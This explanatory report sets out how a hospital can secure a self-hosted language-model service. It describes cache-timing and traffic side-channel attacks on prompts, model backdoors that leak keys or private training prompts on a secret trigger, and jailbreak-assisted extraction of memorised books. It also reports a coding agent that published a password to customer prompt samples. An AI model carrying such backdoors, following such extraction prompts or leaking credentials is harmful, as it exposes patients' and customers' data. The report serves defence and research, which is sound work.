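Tracking ownership used to be far too slow for serving. One system that tracked data inside accelerator programs made them 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT is faster because one user's data is usually stored together in memory and needs only one label. In Shi and colleagues' example, a simple operation processes a batch of *B* requests with *H* numbers each. Tracking every number takes 7 × *B* × *H* steps, while GIFT takes 2 × *B* + 1. For 32 requests of 8,192 numbers, that is 65 steps instead of about 1.8 million. GIFT's monitor runs these steps on the CPU while the accelerator is busy with earlier operations.

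On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 accelerators, GIFT handled at most 4.1% fewer requests with vLLM and 2.3% fewer with DistServe, another serving framework. A second version, GIFT-CC, adds protected hardware to keep out administrators as well. It handled up to 10.7% fewer requests than unprotected serving, mainly because that hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerator.

GIFT requires developers to help write the ownership rule for each type of operation, and the existing library covers 29 types. It doesn't address timing leaks. It also covers serving but not training, where the purpose is to combine many patients' notes into the same few numbers. Two copies of the model are simpler for the hospital, but for a service with too many tenants to separate physically, containing a compromised serving program is worth a loss of about 4%.

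### Model files that run code

A malicious model file could trigger the flaw that Shi and colleagues used against vLLM. Many older model files use pickle, the same format that caused the ShadowMQ flaws. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the loading program carries them out. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program, so opening the file may be enough to compromise the server. Attackers have done this, and security researchers at F5 Labs, cited by Help Net Security, warn that scans by model-sharing sites do not guarantee a file is safe.

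Newer formats such as SafeTensors and GGUF store the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no code to run. The program that reads the file could still have a bug, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a GGUF reader on altered files more than 12 million times in 24 hours. They found no crashes, and no malformed files that loaded. One day of testing can't prove that the reader is safe, but a format without code to run gives an attacker far fewer opportunities. The hospital should accept only such formats, and convert any older file in an isolated virtual machine with no network connection.

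A safe format protects the server from the file, but the model itself may still misbehave. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented accelerator to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When the altered model was run in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. In a separate experiment, BadEngram, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

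Checking a model file's signature detects some of these attacks. It would reveal that a criminal had replaced Alibaba's signed file with an altered copy, but not that the file already contained a backdoor when the key's owner signed it. The check also fails if the hospital trusts the wrong key, because a criminal can produce a valid signature for an altered model with their own key.

The hospital's own adapters carry the same risk, so the nightly job shouldn't automatically sign whatever it produces. Encrypting the file wouldn't remove a backdoor.

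### Rules for the hospital's server

Training and serving should run under different accounts, in the separate virtual machines described above. The training account can read the patient notes and write new adapters to a holding folder, but it can't read live prompts or change the adapters in service. The serving accounts can read approved adapters but not the notes. Administrators should use personal accounts with a second login factor, and the vendor's remote account should stay disabled until the hospital needs it. A few people will still need control of the host, which lets them reach everything on it, so the hospital should require two people to approve that access.

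The networks should follow the same division. The serving machines accept requests only from the hospital's own applications, and the training machine accepts none from users. The job scheduler and monitoring tools are on a third network for administrators, and each requires a login. All the machines should have access only to approved outside addresses, with a cap on outbound traffic to slow the theft of large files.

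New adapters should have only one way into service. A separate promotion account collects the adapter from the holding folder, checks its format, and runs the quality and safety tests. It signs the adapter only after a named member of staff approves the results, using a key that neither the training nor the serving accounts can use. The serving software loads nothing without that signature. The hospital keeps the previous adapter so that it can switch back quickly. Downloaded models and updates from the vendor should go through the same process.

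The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to fix the browser flaw in Ray, which is a useful benchmark for patching. The Langflow flaw behind the ransomware attack had been on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025, more than a year before The Hacker News reported the attack in July 2026. A reasonable rule for the hospital would be to patch within three days any flaw that attackers already exploit, or that lets someone run code without a login or escape from a container, and to patch the rest within 30 days. If no patch is ready, staff should block or switch off the affected component. Staff can install updates during the daily evening changeover. For an appliance, the vendor's contract should promise the same deadlines.

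Some intruders will get through anyway, so the hospital needs logs that would reveal them, stored on another machine where the server's administrators can't alter them.

| Log | Entry that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Logins | Vendor or administrator access at an unexpected time or from a new place |
| Job scheduler | A job from an unknown account, or any training job during the day |
| Containers | An unapproved container, or one with access to the Docker socket |
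| Patient notes | Any attempt by a serving account to open them |
| Adapter loading | A file whose fingerprint is missing from the promotion record |
| Accelerator health | A jump in memory errors, or an unexplained reset |
| Model answers | One tenant's planted marker in another tenant's answer |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends placing unique invented strings in one tenant's data and searching for them in the answers other tenants receive. The hospital could include a fictional patient with an unmistakable name in test requests from the wards. If that name appears in a billing answer, the separation has failed somewhere.

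Staff should respond promptly to memory errors, because Lin and colleagues found in their GPUThor tests that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The monitoring tools also need protection. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 2,000 servers publishing accelerator data to the internet without requiring a login. On about a quarter of them, an attacker might have been able to crash the monitoring tool by flooding it with requests. If the hospital's accelerator readings suddenly stop, staff should treat this as a possible attack.

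## Keeping prompts and answers private during serving

Separate machines and accounts limit what an intruder can reach, but prompts can also leak from a server that is working as intended. Response times and the sizes of encrypted messages are side channels, which reveal something about a prompt to people who never see its text. Uncleared memory and routine logs contain the text. If the hospital rented its model, every company that handled a request could also keep a copy.

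### Testing guesses against a shared cache

With prefix caching, a server responds sooner to a request that begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, and the sender can measure the difference. If the server processes prompts at 10,000 tokens a second, a 2,000-token opening takes 0.2 seconds when it is new and almost no time when it is cached. If a hospital's wards and billing office shared a cache, a billing clerk with a copy of a referral letter could submit it, time the first word of the answer, and learn whether a doctor had recently pasted in the same letter.

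The order of the text in a prompt affects how much a guess reveals. Cached keys and values depend on every token before them, so a match ends at the first difference. Suppose the wards' software puts the patient's name first, followed by 2,000 tokens of standing instructions. If a clerk guesses the right name, the server reads the whole opening from the cache, while a wrong name takes the full 0.2 seconds to process. Testing 1,000 names would take a little over three minutes. If the instructions come first, they are in the cache for everyone, and guessing a five-token name correctly saves only half a millisecond. The clerk also gets only one clean attempt at each name, because the server caches wrong guesses too.

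When time differences are too small to measure reliably, an attacker can instead watch the order in which answers arrive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an attack called PromptPeek in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper at the NDSS security conference. The serving framework SGLang can move requests that match more of the cache to the front of the queue. PromptPeek takes the part of a prompt it has already recovered and creates several versions, each ending in a different candidate for the next token. The attacker's own language model proposes the candidates. PromptPeek sends these versions together with filler requests. The version that moves ahead in the queue contains the right token, and the attack then repeats the process for the next one.

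In tests, PromptPeek could reconstruct prompts when the attacker knew only the template around the user's text, only the user's text, or neither. However, the attack needs many requests for each token and has to finish before the server discards the victim's cache entries. Limiting how many requests each account can send would slow the attack and make it easier to notice.

Some commercial services have shared caches between unrelated customers. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent a prompt from one account, then sent the same opening from another and checked whether responses came back faster than they did for new text. They repeated this many times and used a statistical test to rule out chance. Seven of the 17 providers they audited, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the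 researchers reported the problem. Sharing caches was common at the time, but the audit is too old to show what any provider does now, so customers have to ask their provider.

Network distance offers little protection against attackers who use response times to detect cached requests. Ibrahim and colleagues timed 50 cached and 50 uncached requests on each of four models, first on one machine and then over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. In both settings, a simple cut-off time separated the two groups without error. When they simulated much more variable network delays, the separation stayed perfect until the standard deviation of the delays exceeded 100 milliseconds. At a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds, the two groups overlapped noticeably for three of the four models.

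Those tests used small models on consumer software, where caching saved between 0.8 and 2.7 seconds. The hospital's gap of 0.2 seconds would be harder to detect from far away. If network delays vary by 100 milliseconds, a cached request would be faster than an uncached one about 92% of the time. On the hospital's own network, where delays are far steadier, one measurement would often be enough to tell them apart, although a busy server adds delays too.

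### Reading encrypted traffic by size and timing

A cache attack requires an account on the server. Someone who can only watch the network can still see the length and timing of each message, although encryption hides its contents. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own message, the message sizes show how many characters each token has.

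Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn such sequences of token lengths back into text. They accurately reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Providers could defeat this version of the attack by padding each message with meaningless bytes, so that its size no longer matches the length of its token.

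Microsoft's Whisper Leak attack tries to work out only whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, using the pattern of packet sizes and arrival times over the whole answer. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports success rates above 98% against models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The attacker could be an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the user. For a hospital, the topic alone can be confidential. An eavesdropper who learns that a doctor at a small clinic has just asked about HIV treatment may be able to guess which patient the question concerned.

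A detector with a 98% success rate can still raise many false alarms when the chosen topic is rare. *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), therefore estimates how well detection would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. For many of the models, a detector set to raise no false alarms could still catch 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic. It would miss most individual users, but it would be enough for a government that wanted names to investigate.

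Techniques that speed up serving can add their own patterns to the traffic. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Correct guesses reach the user in a burst, so an observer of the traffic can tell which parts of an answer were easy to predict. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei and colleagues used these bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. They succeeded more than 75% of the time with each of four decoding methods when the model's answers varied little between runs. Identifying one of 50 known prompts is much easier than reading an unknown one, but many hospital applications send the same few standard questions.

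Padding adds little data. If the hospital's server padded every token to 64 bytes, a 500-token answer would take up 32 KB, less than many pictures on a web page. But padding each token leaves the timing and number of tokens visible. Batching, or sending several tokens together, hides more of the timing but makes the user wait. At 25 tokens a second, groups of ten would arrive every 0.4 seconds. If the server held back the whole 500-token answer, the user would see nothing for 20 seconds.

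McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, batching and dummy messages each made their attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A stronger method combines padding with a fixed schedule, such as sending one 256-byte message every half second until the answer ends. Our doctor's 500-token summary would then take 40 messages and about 10 KB. An observer could still see how long the answer took, but the server could partly hide this by sending empty messages until the next multiple of ten seconds.

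### What stays in memory and log files

The server's memory may hold old prompts even when nobody can learn anything from the traffic, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in their test with 12 tenants on an ordinary processor. They then checked whether moving the work to an accelerator would help, by running part of the computation of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a GPU.

Ibrahim and colleagues found nine planted markers, each a unique random string, in the host machine's main memory after one request. After two more requests to the same process, they could recover all 16 markers they had planted. In a separate measurement, the original nine were still in memory after ten idle seconds. The accelerator did not remove the cause, because software on the host still has to receive each prompt, insert it into a template and split it into tokens. The researchers tested only one model this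 way and did not test one that ran entirely on an accelerator.

After the serving process was shut down, no markers were found in the memory it had used. This supports the hospital's habit of ending the process every evening, but a whole day of patient records may accumulate in memory before then. Another program running under the same operating-system account might be able to read them. The records can also reach the disk if the process crashes and the system saves a copy of its memory for debugging, or if the machine runs short of memory and moves some of it to disk.

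Some software is designed to write prompts to disk. In the same study, LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, kept a plain-text log of prompts by default, and the researchers found markers in it from sessions days earlier. New markers stopped appearing after they switched off one setting and restarted the program. They found no prompts in the files of Ollama, a similar program, and neither program sent prompts over the internet during the tests.

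On any system, staff can check where prompts are stored by putting a random string in a test prompt, waiting a day, and searching the disks, logs and backups for it. This will often turn up copies that nobody had listed, such as one in an error report or in a debugging log that an engineer forgot to turn off.

### Following planted secrets through rented services

An organisation that rents its model cannot search the provider's disks and may not even know which companies handle its prompts. Many developers use a router, a service that accepts requests through a single interface and passes each one to a hosting company, which may forward it again. IT之家's *近 200 万条请求揭开 AI 隐私漏洞* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, explains that each of these intermediaries may decrypt the prompt, so encrypted connections protect it only in transit between companies.

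In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) investigated what happens to prompts along these routes. Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos, whose team sent nearly two million requests between July and November 2026. The requests carried secrets created for the test, including one-time web links, fake logins and keys to empty AWS accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret appeared in only one request to one provider. When someone later used a secret, the team knew which request had leaked.

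This method detects only people who use the links or passwords they find. It would miss someone who copied a patient's record, which has no link to open or password to try, so the results set a lower limit on how much leaked. An opened link may mean only that an automatic scanner followed it. The use of a stolen password is much stronger evidence of bad intent.

The most serious results came from at least three hosting companies that attackers had apparently broken into. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that in the worst case, attackers took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, and that none of the three companies knew of the theft until Dragos told them. The attackers tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on paid AI models, and created their own accounts so they could return. In total, they made tens of thousands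 of AWS requests with the keys.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the hosting company had rejected before they reached a model. Moore infers that the attackers copied traffic as it entered the company's systems. A promise not to store prompts would not have helped these customers, because the attackers copied the requests before the company would have stored them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the same systems handled real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

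Other leaks needed no break-in, because several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore's team identified these resellers by sending the same request to the same model through different sellers and checking which routes led to the use of a secret. For buyers, a reseller's access to prompts matters as much as its honesty, because a single dishonest employee could leak any prompt the reseller can log.

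### MiniMax and the providers' replies

Third, companies ignored customers' privacy settings. Many services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds among requests marked for zero retention or no data collection, so these settings seem to have given no protection.

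Moore later identified the laboratory as MiniMax. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after the requests. One link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. None of this happened when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, so the leak came from MiniMax's cloud service. An organisation that downloads the weights and runs them itself would avoid it.

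MiniMax replied that its security system had collected web links from messages and opened some of them to check for threats. The company said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and had found no sign in the requests it examined that customers' conversations had reached outsiders. Automatic scanning could explain the visits from Singapore but does not explain the link in the chat channel. It also means that MiniMax stored parts of prompts whose senders had asked that nothing be stored.

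Scanning also does not explain some later events. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* reports that after the link-opening stopped on October 22, Dragos saw attempts to download private software code mentioned in its requests. Nobody has established who made those attempts or whether they succeeded, and MiniMax's statement did not address them.

Other companies traced their own leaks to a variety of causes:

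| Company | What it says happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a password for a private store of prompt samples, and an outsider downloaded them | Some requests from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests | October 21 and 22, possibly until November 8 |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | May 28 to November 11 |
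| Atlas Cloud | Links from customers' prompts were opened after it forwarded the prompts to MiniMax | Requests to three MiniMax models |

The first three accounts come from ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, and the fourth from The Standard. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI had collected its samples with authorisation, for software testing. The downloaded samples included five credentials that Dragos had planted. Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China, but this did not control what MiniMax's software did with the prompts.

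OpenRouter, a popular router that carried many of the test requests, responded by removing three hosting companies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are hosting companies' connection points for particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautions. The company notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

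ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita as the three companies that OpenRouter removed, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not identified the removed companies by December 1. All three had published notices about their incidents, which may be why some news outlets connected them with the removals.

### Five protections, in order

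An organisation that runs its own server can sensibly start with the leaks that any user could exploit, then move on to the others.

1. Give each tenant its own cache. The hospital's wards and billing office already have separate copies of the model, and so separate caches, but staff on different wards still share one. vLLM can restrict reuse to requests that carry the same secret value, called a salt. A separate salt for each of 300 users would be too expensive, because 300 copies of a 2,000-token opening take up about 197 GB and the wards' accelerators have only 180 GB to spare. One salt for each of 20 wards needs about 13 GB. GIFT's ownership tracking does not remove the need for this.

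2. Pad streamed answers and send them at fixed intervals. This matters most for staff who connect from home or over public Wi-Fi. Long documents such as discharge summaries don't need streaming at all, because the doctor has to read the whole text before signing it.

3. Clear the memory. Besides ending the serving process every evening, the hospital should stop the system from saving memory to disk, whether after a crash or when memory runs short. It should also erase the KV cache entries that it moves to solid-state disks, which survive the end of the process. Protected hardware can hide memory from administrators, though the pattern in which a program reads memory can still reveal something about the data.

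4. Keep the text of prompts for only a short time. The hospital's long-term record of who asked about which patient can hold a patient number instead of the full conversation. The conversation itself could go into a separate encrypted log that the server deletes after, say, 30 days. Staff should remove passwords and keys before anything enters either log. A short deadline also limits how much text the nightly training job could pick up by mistake.

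5. If the hospital rents a model, sign a contract directly with the company that runs it. Moore's first recommendation is to run models on one's own machines where possible, and the second is to deal directly with a major provider and avoid a router's standard pool of hosting companies. The contract should name every company that will receive the prompts and forbid forwarding them to others.

Zero retention terms vary widely, so buyers should check what each contract means by them. CNews (2026) describes a comparison of 15 suppliers made by Nodul, a Russian company that sells a platform for building AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic grant zero retention by individual agreement, while Fireworks AI advertises it as the default for ordinary use of open models. Yandex AI Studio lets customers switch off logging for service improvement, but one of its interfaces can still keep results for up to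 30 days. None of the three Russian cloud providers in the comparison promised full zero retention in its public contracts.

A contract lets the hospital hold the provider responsible for a breach, but it doesn't help the hospital detect one that the provider hasn't noticed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends that customers plant fake credentials and treat any use of them as an incident. The hospital could add one to an invented patient's record and send that record through the rented service every week. An organisation with no server of its own should put the direct contract and the planted credentials ahead of the other listed measures, since the provider controls the cache, the memory and the logs.

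## Keeping training data from coming back out of the model

Fine-tuning leaves some of the training text in the model's weights, so a platform can reveal patient records in its answers even if it keeps every live prompt private. The hospital therefore has to control which notes it trains on, how it trains, and who can use the trained model.

### What a model memorises

Learning the usual layout of a discharge summary helps a model predict every note it trains on, while memorising the exact wording of one note helps only with that note. Memorising becomes more useful each time the same wording reappears, so duplicate records and many passes over a small set of notes both encourage it.

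*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights store training text, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text in an answer. Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract text. But some memorised text never comes out, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the weights don't contain it.

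Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave medical models 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether the continuation reproduced 30 tokens in a row from that text. On clinical guidelines, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meditron did this 10.5% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version, which is the size of the hospital's model, did it 21.8% of the time. Llama 2, the general model from which the smaller Meditron was made, did so 1.2% of the time. Repetition in the training text also had an effect, as 192 of 400 memorised passages from the guidelines were identical disclaimers.

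The researchers also studied models fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Fine-tuning improved diagnosis, but the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the patient details covered by US privacy rules. A manual review of 200 outputs found 98 cases of other sensitive material, such as family relationships and treatment details. At the same rate, the hospital's 50,000 notes would yield about 16,000 protected details. The true number could be far higher or lower, since it depends on the model, the training settings and how thoroughly someone searches for them.

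### Recovering a text and recognising one

Extraction gives an attacker text they did not have. Membership inference reveals whether a record the attacker already has, or can guess, was in the training data. That can be just as harmful. If the hospital trained an adapter only on notes from its HIV clinic, anyone who confirmed that a neighbour's note was among them would learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

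The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Much shorter matches can happen by chance, especially in medical notes full of stock phrases.

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) built an attack that combined five measures of a model's output, including its error and its confidence. They tested it on 5,586 hospital discharge notes from the training data and 5,586 others. Against a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, and no other protection, the attack scored an AUC of 0.565. This means it had a 56.5% chance of ranking a random training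 record above a random outside one, compared with 50% for guessing. The adapter's small size gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

An average like this can hide serious leaks, because an attack may fail on most patients but identify a few with near certainty. A more useful measure is the true-positive rate (the share of training records the attack detects) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outside records it wrongly flags). Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 local residents, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. With a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack flags 100 real patients and 99 other people. If the false-positive rate were 5%, it would wrongly flag 4,950 people, and a flag would be very weak evidence that someone was in the training data.

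### From scattered passages to whole books

An attacker can combine training data extraction with membership inference. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had a language model generate text from an almost empty prompt, then used membership inference to pick out the passages the model had probably memorised. Wang and Luan cite this work as evidence that progress in one attack helps the other. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial service with safety training, by sending it simple, repetitive prompts.

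Later work recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times more than the researchers' worst-case estimates. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening prompt.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried four commercial services in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it refused, they sent random variations of the request until one worked, a simple form of jailbreak. They then asked for more text until the model refused, reached the end or used up a fixed number of requests. These are the results from one run on the same Harry Potter book:

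| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking, and newer models have replaced all four. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. A famous novel also appears many times in web data, whole or quoted, while most patient notes appear once. The Yale results are a better guide to what the hospital's adapter might leak, but the book results show that safety training does not reliably stop a model from reproducing memorised text.

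Fine-tuning data can leak too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered examples that developers had used in the last stages of training. Counting only close textual matches would have missed at least nine tenths of the recovered data because of trivial differences in wording. Similarly, a filter that blocks only exact copies of patient notes would let slightly reworded copies through.

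Further training can also make a model reproduce text it learned earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three large models on novels and reported that they could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some other books. Cooper, who worked on both of the earlier book studies, disputes this figure because it counts matches as short as five words, pooled from about 30,000 answers for a typical book, and because the prompts contained plot summaries that could leak the book's wording. But Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. If the hospital builds each new adapter on the previous one, tonight's training could make last month's notes easier to extract.

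### A base model prepared to leak

A malicious supplier can prepare a model so that it leaks whatever its customers later train it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, demonstrated the attack in three steps:

1. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to answer a secret instruction by repeating prompts from its training data.
2. A customer fine-tunes the model on private data. The link to the secret instruction survives, but the model now repeats the customer's prompts.
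3. The supplier sends the secret instruction to the customer's service and collects the answers.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private prompts word for word, and 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the prompts began with. The attack needs no access to the weights. The tampered models scored as well as untampered ones on general tests, so neither the hospital's quality checks nor its signature check would catch them.

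Asking a model to repeat its training prompts can expose the tampering if the secret instruction is ordinary English, but this failed when the instruction was a meaningless string. Training for more passes over the data made the leak worse.

The attack depends on a default setting in several fine-tuning tools that trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers. A customer can train on the answers alone, but the model may still memorise those. This wouldn't protect the hospital's nightly job, which trains on every word of each note. The hospital's best protections are to use a supplier it has reason to trust and to limit who can send requests.

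### Choosing and cleaning the text

The simplest way to keep a record out of the model is not to train on it. The hospital should exclude all prompt logs by default and approve each data source separately. Before it approves a source, its data-protection staff should check that patients and employees have been told their data will be used for training, and that their consent or another legal basis covers that use. Permission to use a record for treatment might not extend to training.

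Each approved entry needs a label with the patient number, the source, the permitted use and a deletion date. The nightly job can then reject anything without a valid label. When it trains one department's adapter, it should also reject entries from other departments. If the hospital deletes prompt logs after 30 days, it must delete the copies in the training set on the same day, or they will remain there indefinitely. Often the hospital needs only the final summary that a doctor corrected and signed, and can leave out the original prompt.

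Next, software should remove names, addresses, dates of birth and record numbers. A reader may still recognise the patient from indirect identifiers, such as "the village's only vet, injured by a horse in March". *DP-IPI* (2026) tested a program that finds these details in hospital admission notes and replaces them with words chosen partly at random. The altered notes were about as useful as the originals for medical prediction tasks, while rewriting the whole text reduced their usefulness significantly more. The hospital would still need to check that the program hadn't altered a clinically important detail, such as a job that exposed the patient to asbestos.

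The third step is to delete duplicates. Clinicians often copy yesterday's note into today's and change a few lines, so a search for identical files will miss most of the repetition. The hospital should search for overlapping passages instead, keep one copy of each, and cut standard disclaimers altogether. It should also train with the fewest passes over the data that produce acceptable summaries.

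### Training with differential privacy

Cleaning reduces what a model can memorise but guarantees nothing about the text that remains. Differential privacy adds a guarantee by limiting how much any one record can change the trained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure, D and D′ are two sets of notes that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible trained models. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely that record can make any result. Apart from a small allowance, delta (δ), the record would make no difference at epsilon 0 and can make a result at most 7.4 times as likely at epsilon 2.

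Delta has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability delta would still meet the definition. With 50,000 notes, a delta of 1 in 50,000 would allow the procedure to publish one note on average, so the hospital should set delta well below that.

The usual method changes ordinary training in a few places. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, set out the procedure, which would work like this on the hospital's notes:

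1. **Draw a random batch**, of about 1,000 notes for example.
2. **Compute a separate gradient for each note.** A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each adapter weight to reduce the error on that note.
3. **Clip each gradient.** If its overall length exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks it to C. With C set to 1, an unusual note with a gradient of length 20 counts for no more than an ordinary note of length 1.
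4. **Add the gradients together, then add random noise** to every number in the total. The noise is in proportion to C, so it can hide the largest contribution any single note could make.
5. **Divide by the batch size and update the adapter.**
6. **Account for the total.** Every step reveals a little, so the software combines the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps into one epsilon for the chosen delta.

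The guarantee covers the finished adapter, so it holds no matter how many questions people ask or how clever their attacks are. It protects only the notes used in private training, not anything the base model memorised earlier.

The definition also limits membership inference. According to *That which we call private* (2019), an attack's true-positive rate can be at most

e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

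For an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with delta too small to matter, this gives:

| Epsilon | Largest share of training records the attacker can detect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At epsilon 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which is above 100% and so excludes no possible result. A fuller version of the bound in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

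The table describes the best possible attack, and today's attacks may be far less successful. When Dufour and Duncan attacked their privately trained models, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 at epsilon 2, 4 and 6, about as good as guessing. Private training with a large epsilon may therefore still stop known attacks, but the hospital would be relying on tests rather than a proof.

### Ten notes from one patient

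The guarantee protects whatever the software counts as one record. If each note is a record, a patient with ten notes gets much weaker protection. Removing one note can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^ε, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of e^(10ε). An epsilon of 2 per note becomes 20 for the patient, and e^20 is about 485 million.

Delta grows even faster. For C notes, *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) multiplies it by (e^(Cε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). Ten notes, each with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001, give a patient-level delta of about 759, which guarantees the patient nothing because no probability can exceed 1. To give that patient an epsilon of 2 by this method, the hospital would need an epsilon of 0.2 per note.

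*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that such general conversions are usually loose, and that calculations designed for a particular training method give tighter figures. The hospital can also avoid the conversion by using a method that Chua and colleagues tested. The software draws a batch of people instead of records, averages the gradients from each person's records, and clips that average once. Epsilon then applies to the whole person, however many records they have.

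Another option is to cap the number of notes per patient. Chua and colleagues applied a similar cap to a collection of company emails, in which half the senders had two messages or fewer but one had 5,049. When they kept up to ten messages per sender, choosing the longest ones gave the best results.

Privacy loss from repeated training adds up in the same way. By the simplest calculation, 30 nightly runs at epsilon 2 on the same notes give a total epsilon of 60. More exact accounting gives a lower total, but it still rises with every run. A private version of the hospital's job should therefore run a few times a year rather than nightly. Four runs at a patient-level epsilon of 1 would total at most 4. If each run used different patients, there would be no need to add the epsilons, because each patient would be in only one run.

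### What the noise costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the researchers gave the model the openings of about a million training samples, they detected no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model had some. But VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8% against 71.3%. The researchers consider it about as useful overall as ordinary models from around five years earlier. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for text that spans several sequences. A patient record of 4,096 tokens would fill four, raising the limit on epsilon from 2 to 8.

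Dufour and Duncan's study is the closest match to the hospital's case. They fine-tuned small models on 44,778 discharge notes to assign diagnostic codes. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that were right with the share of correct codes the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
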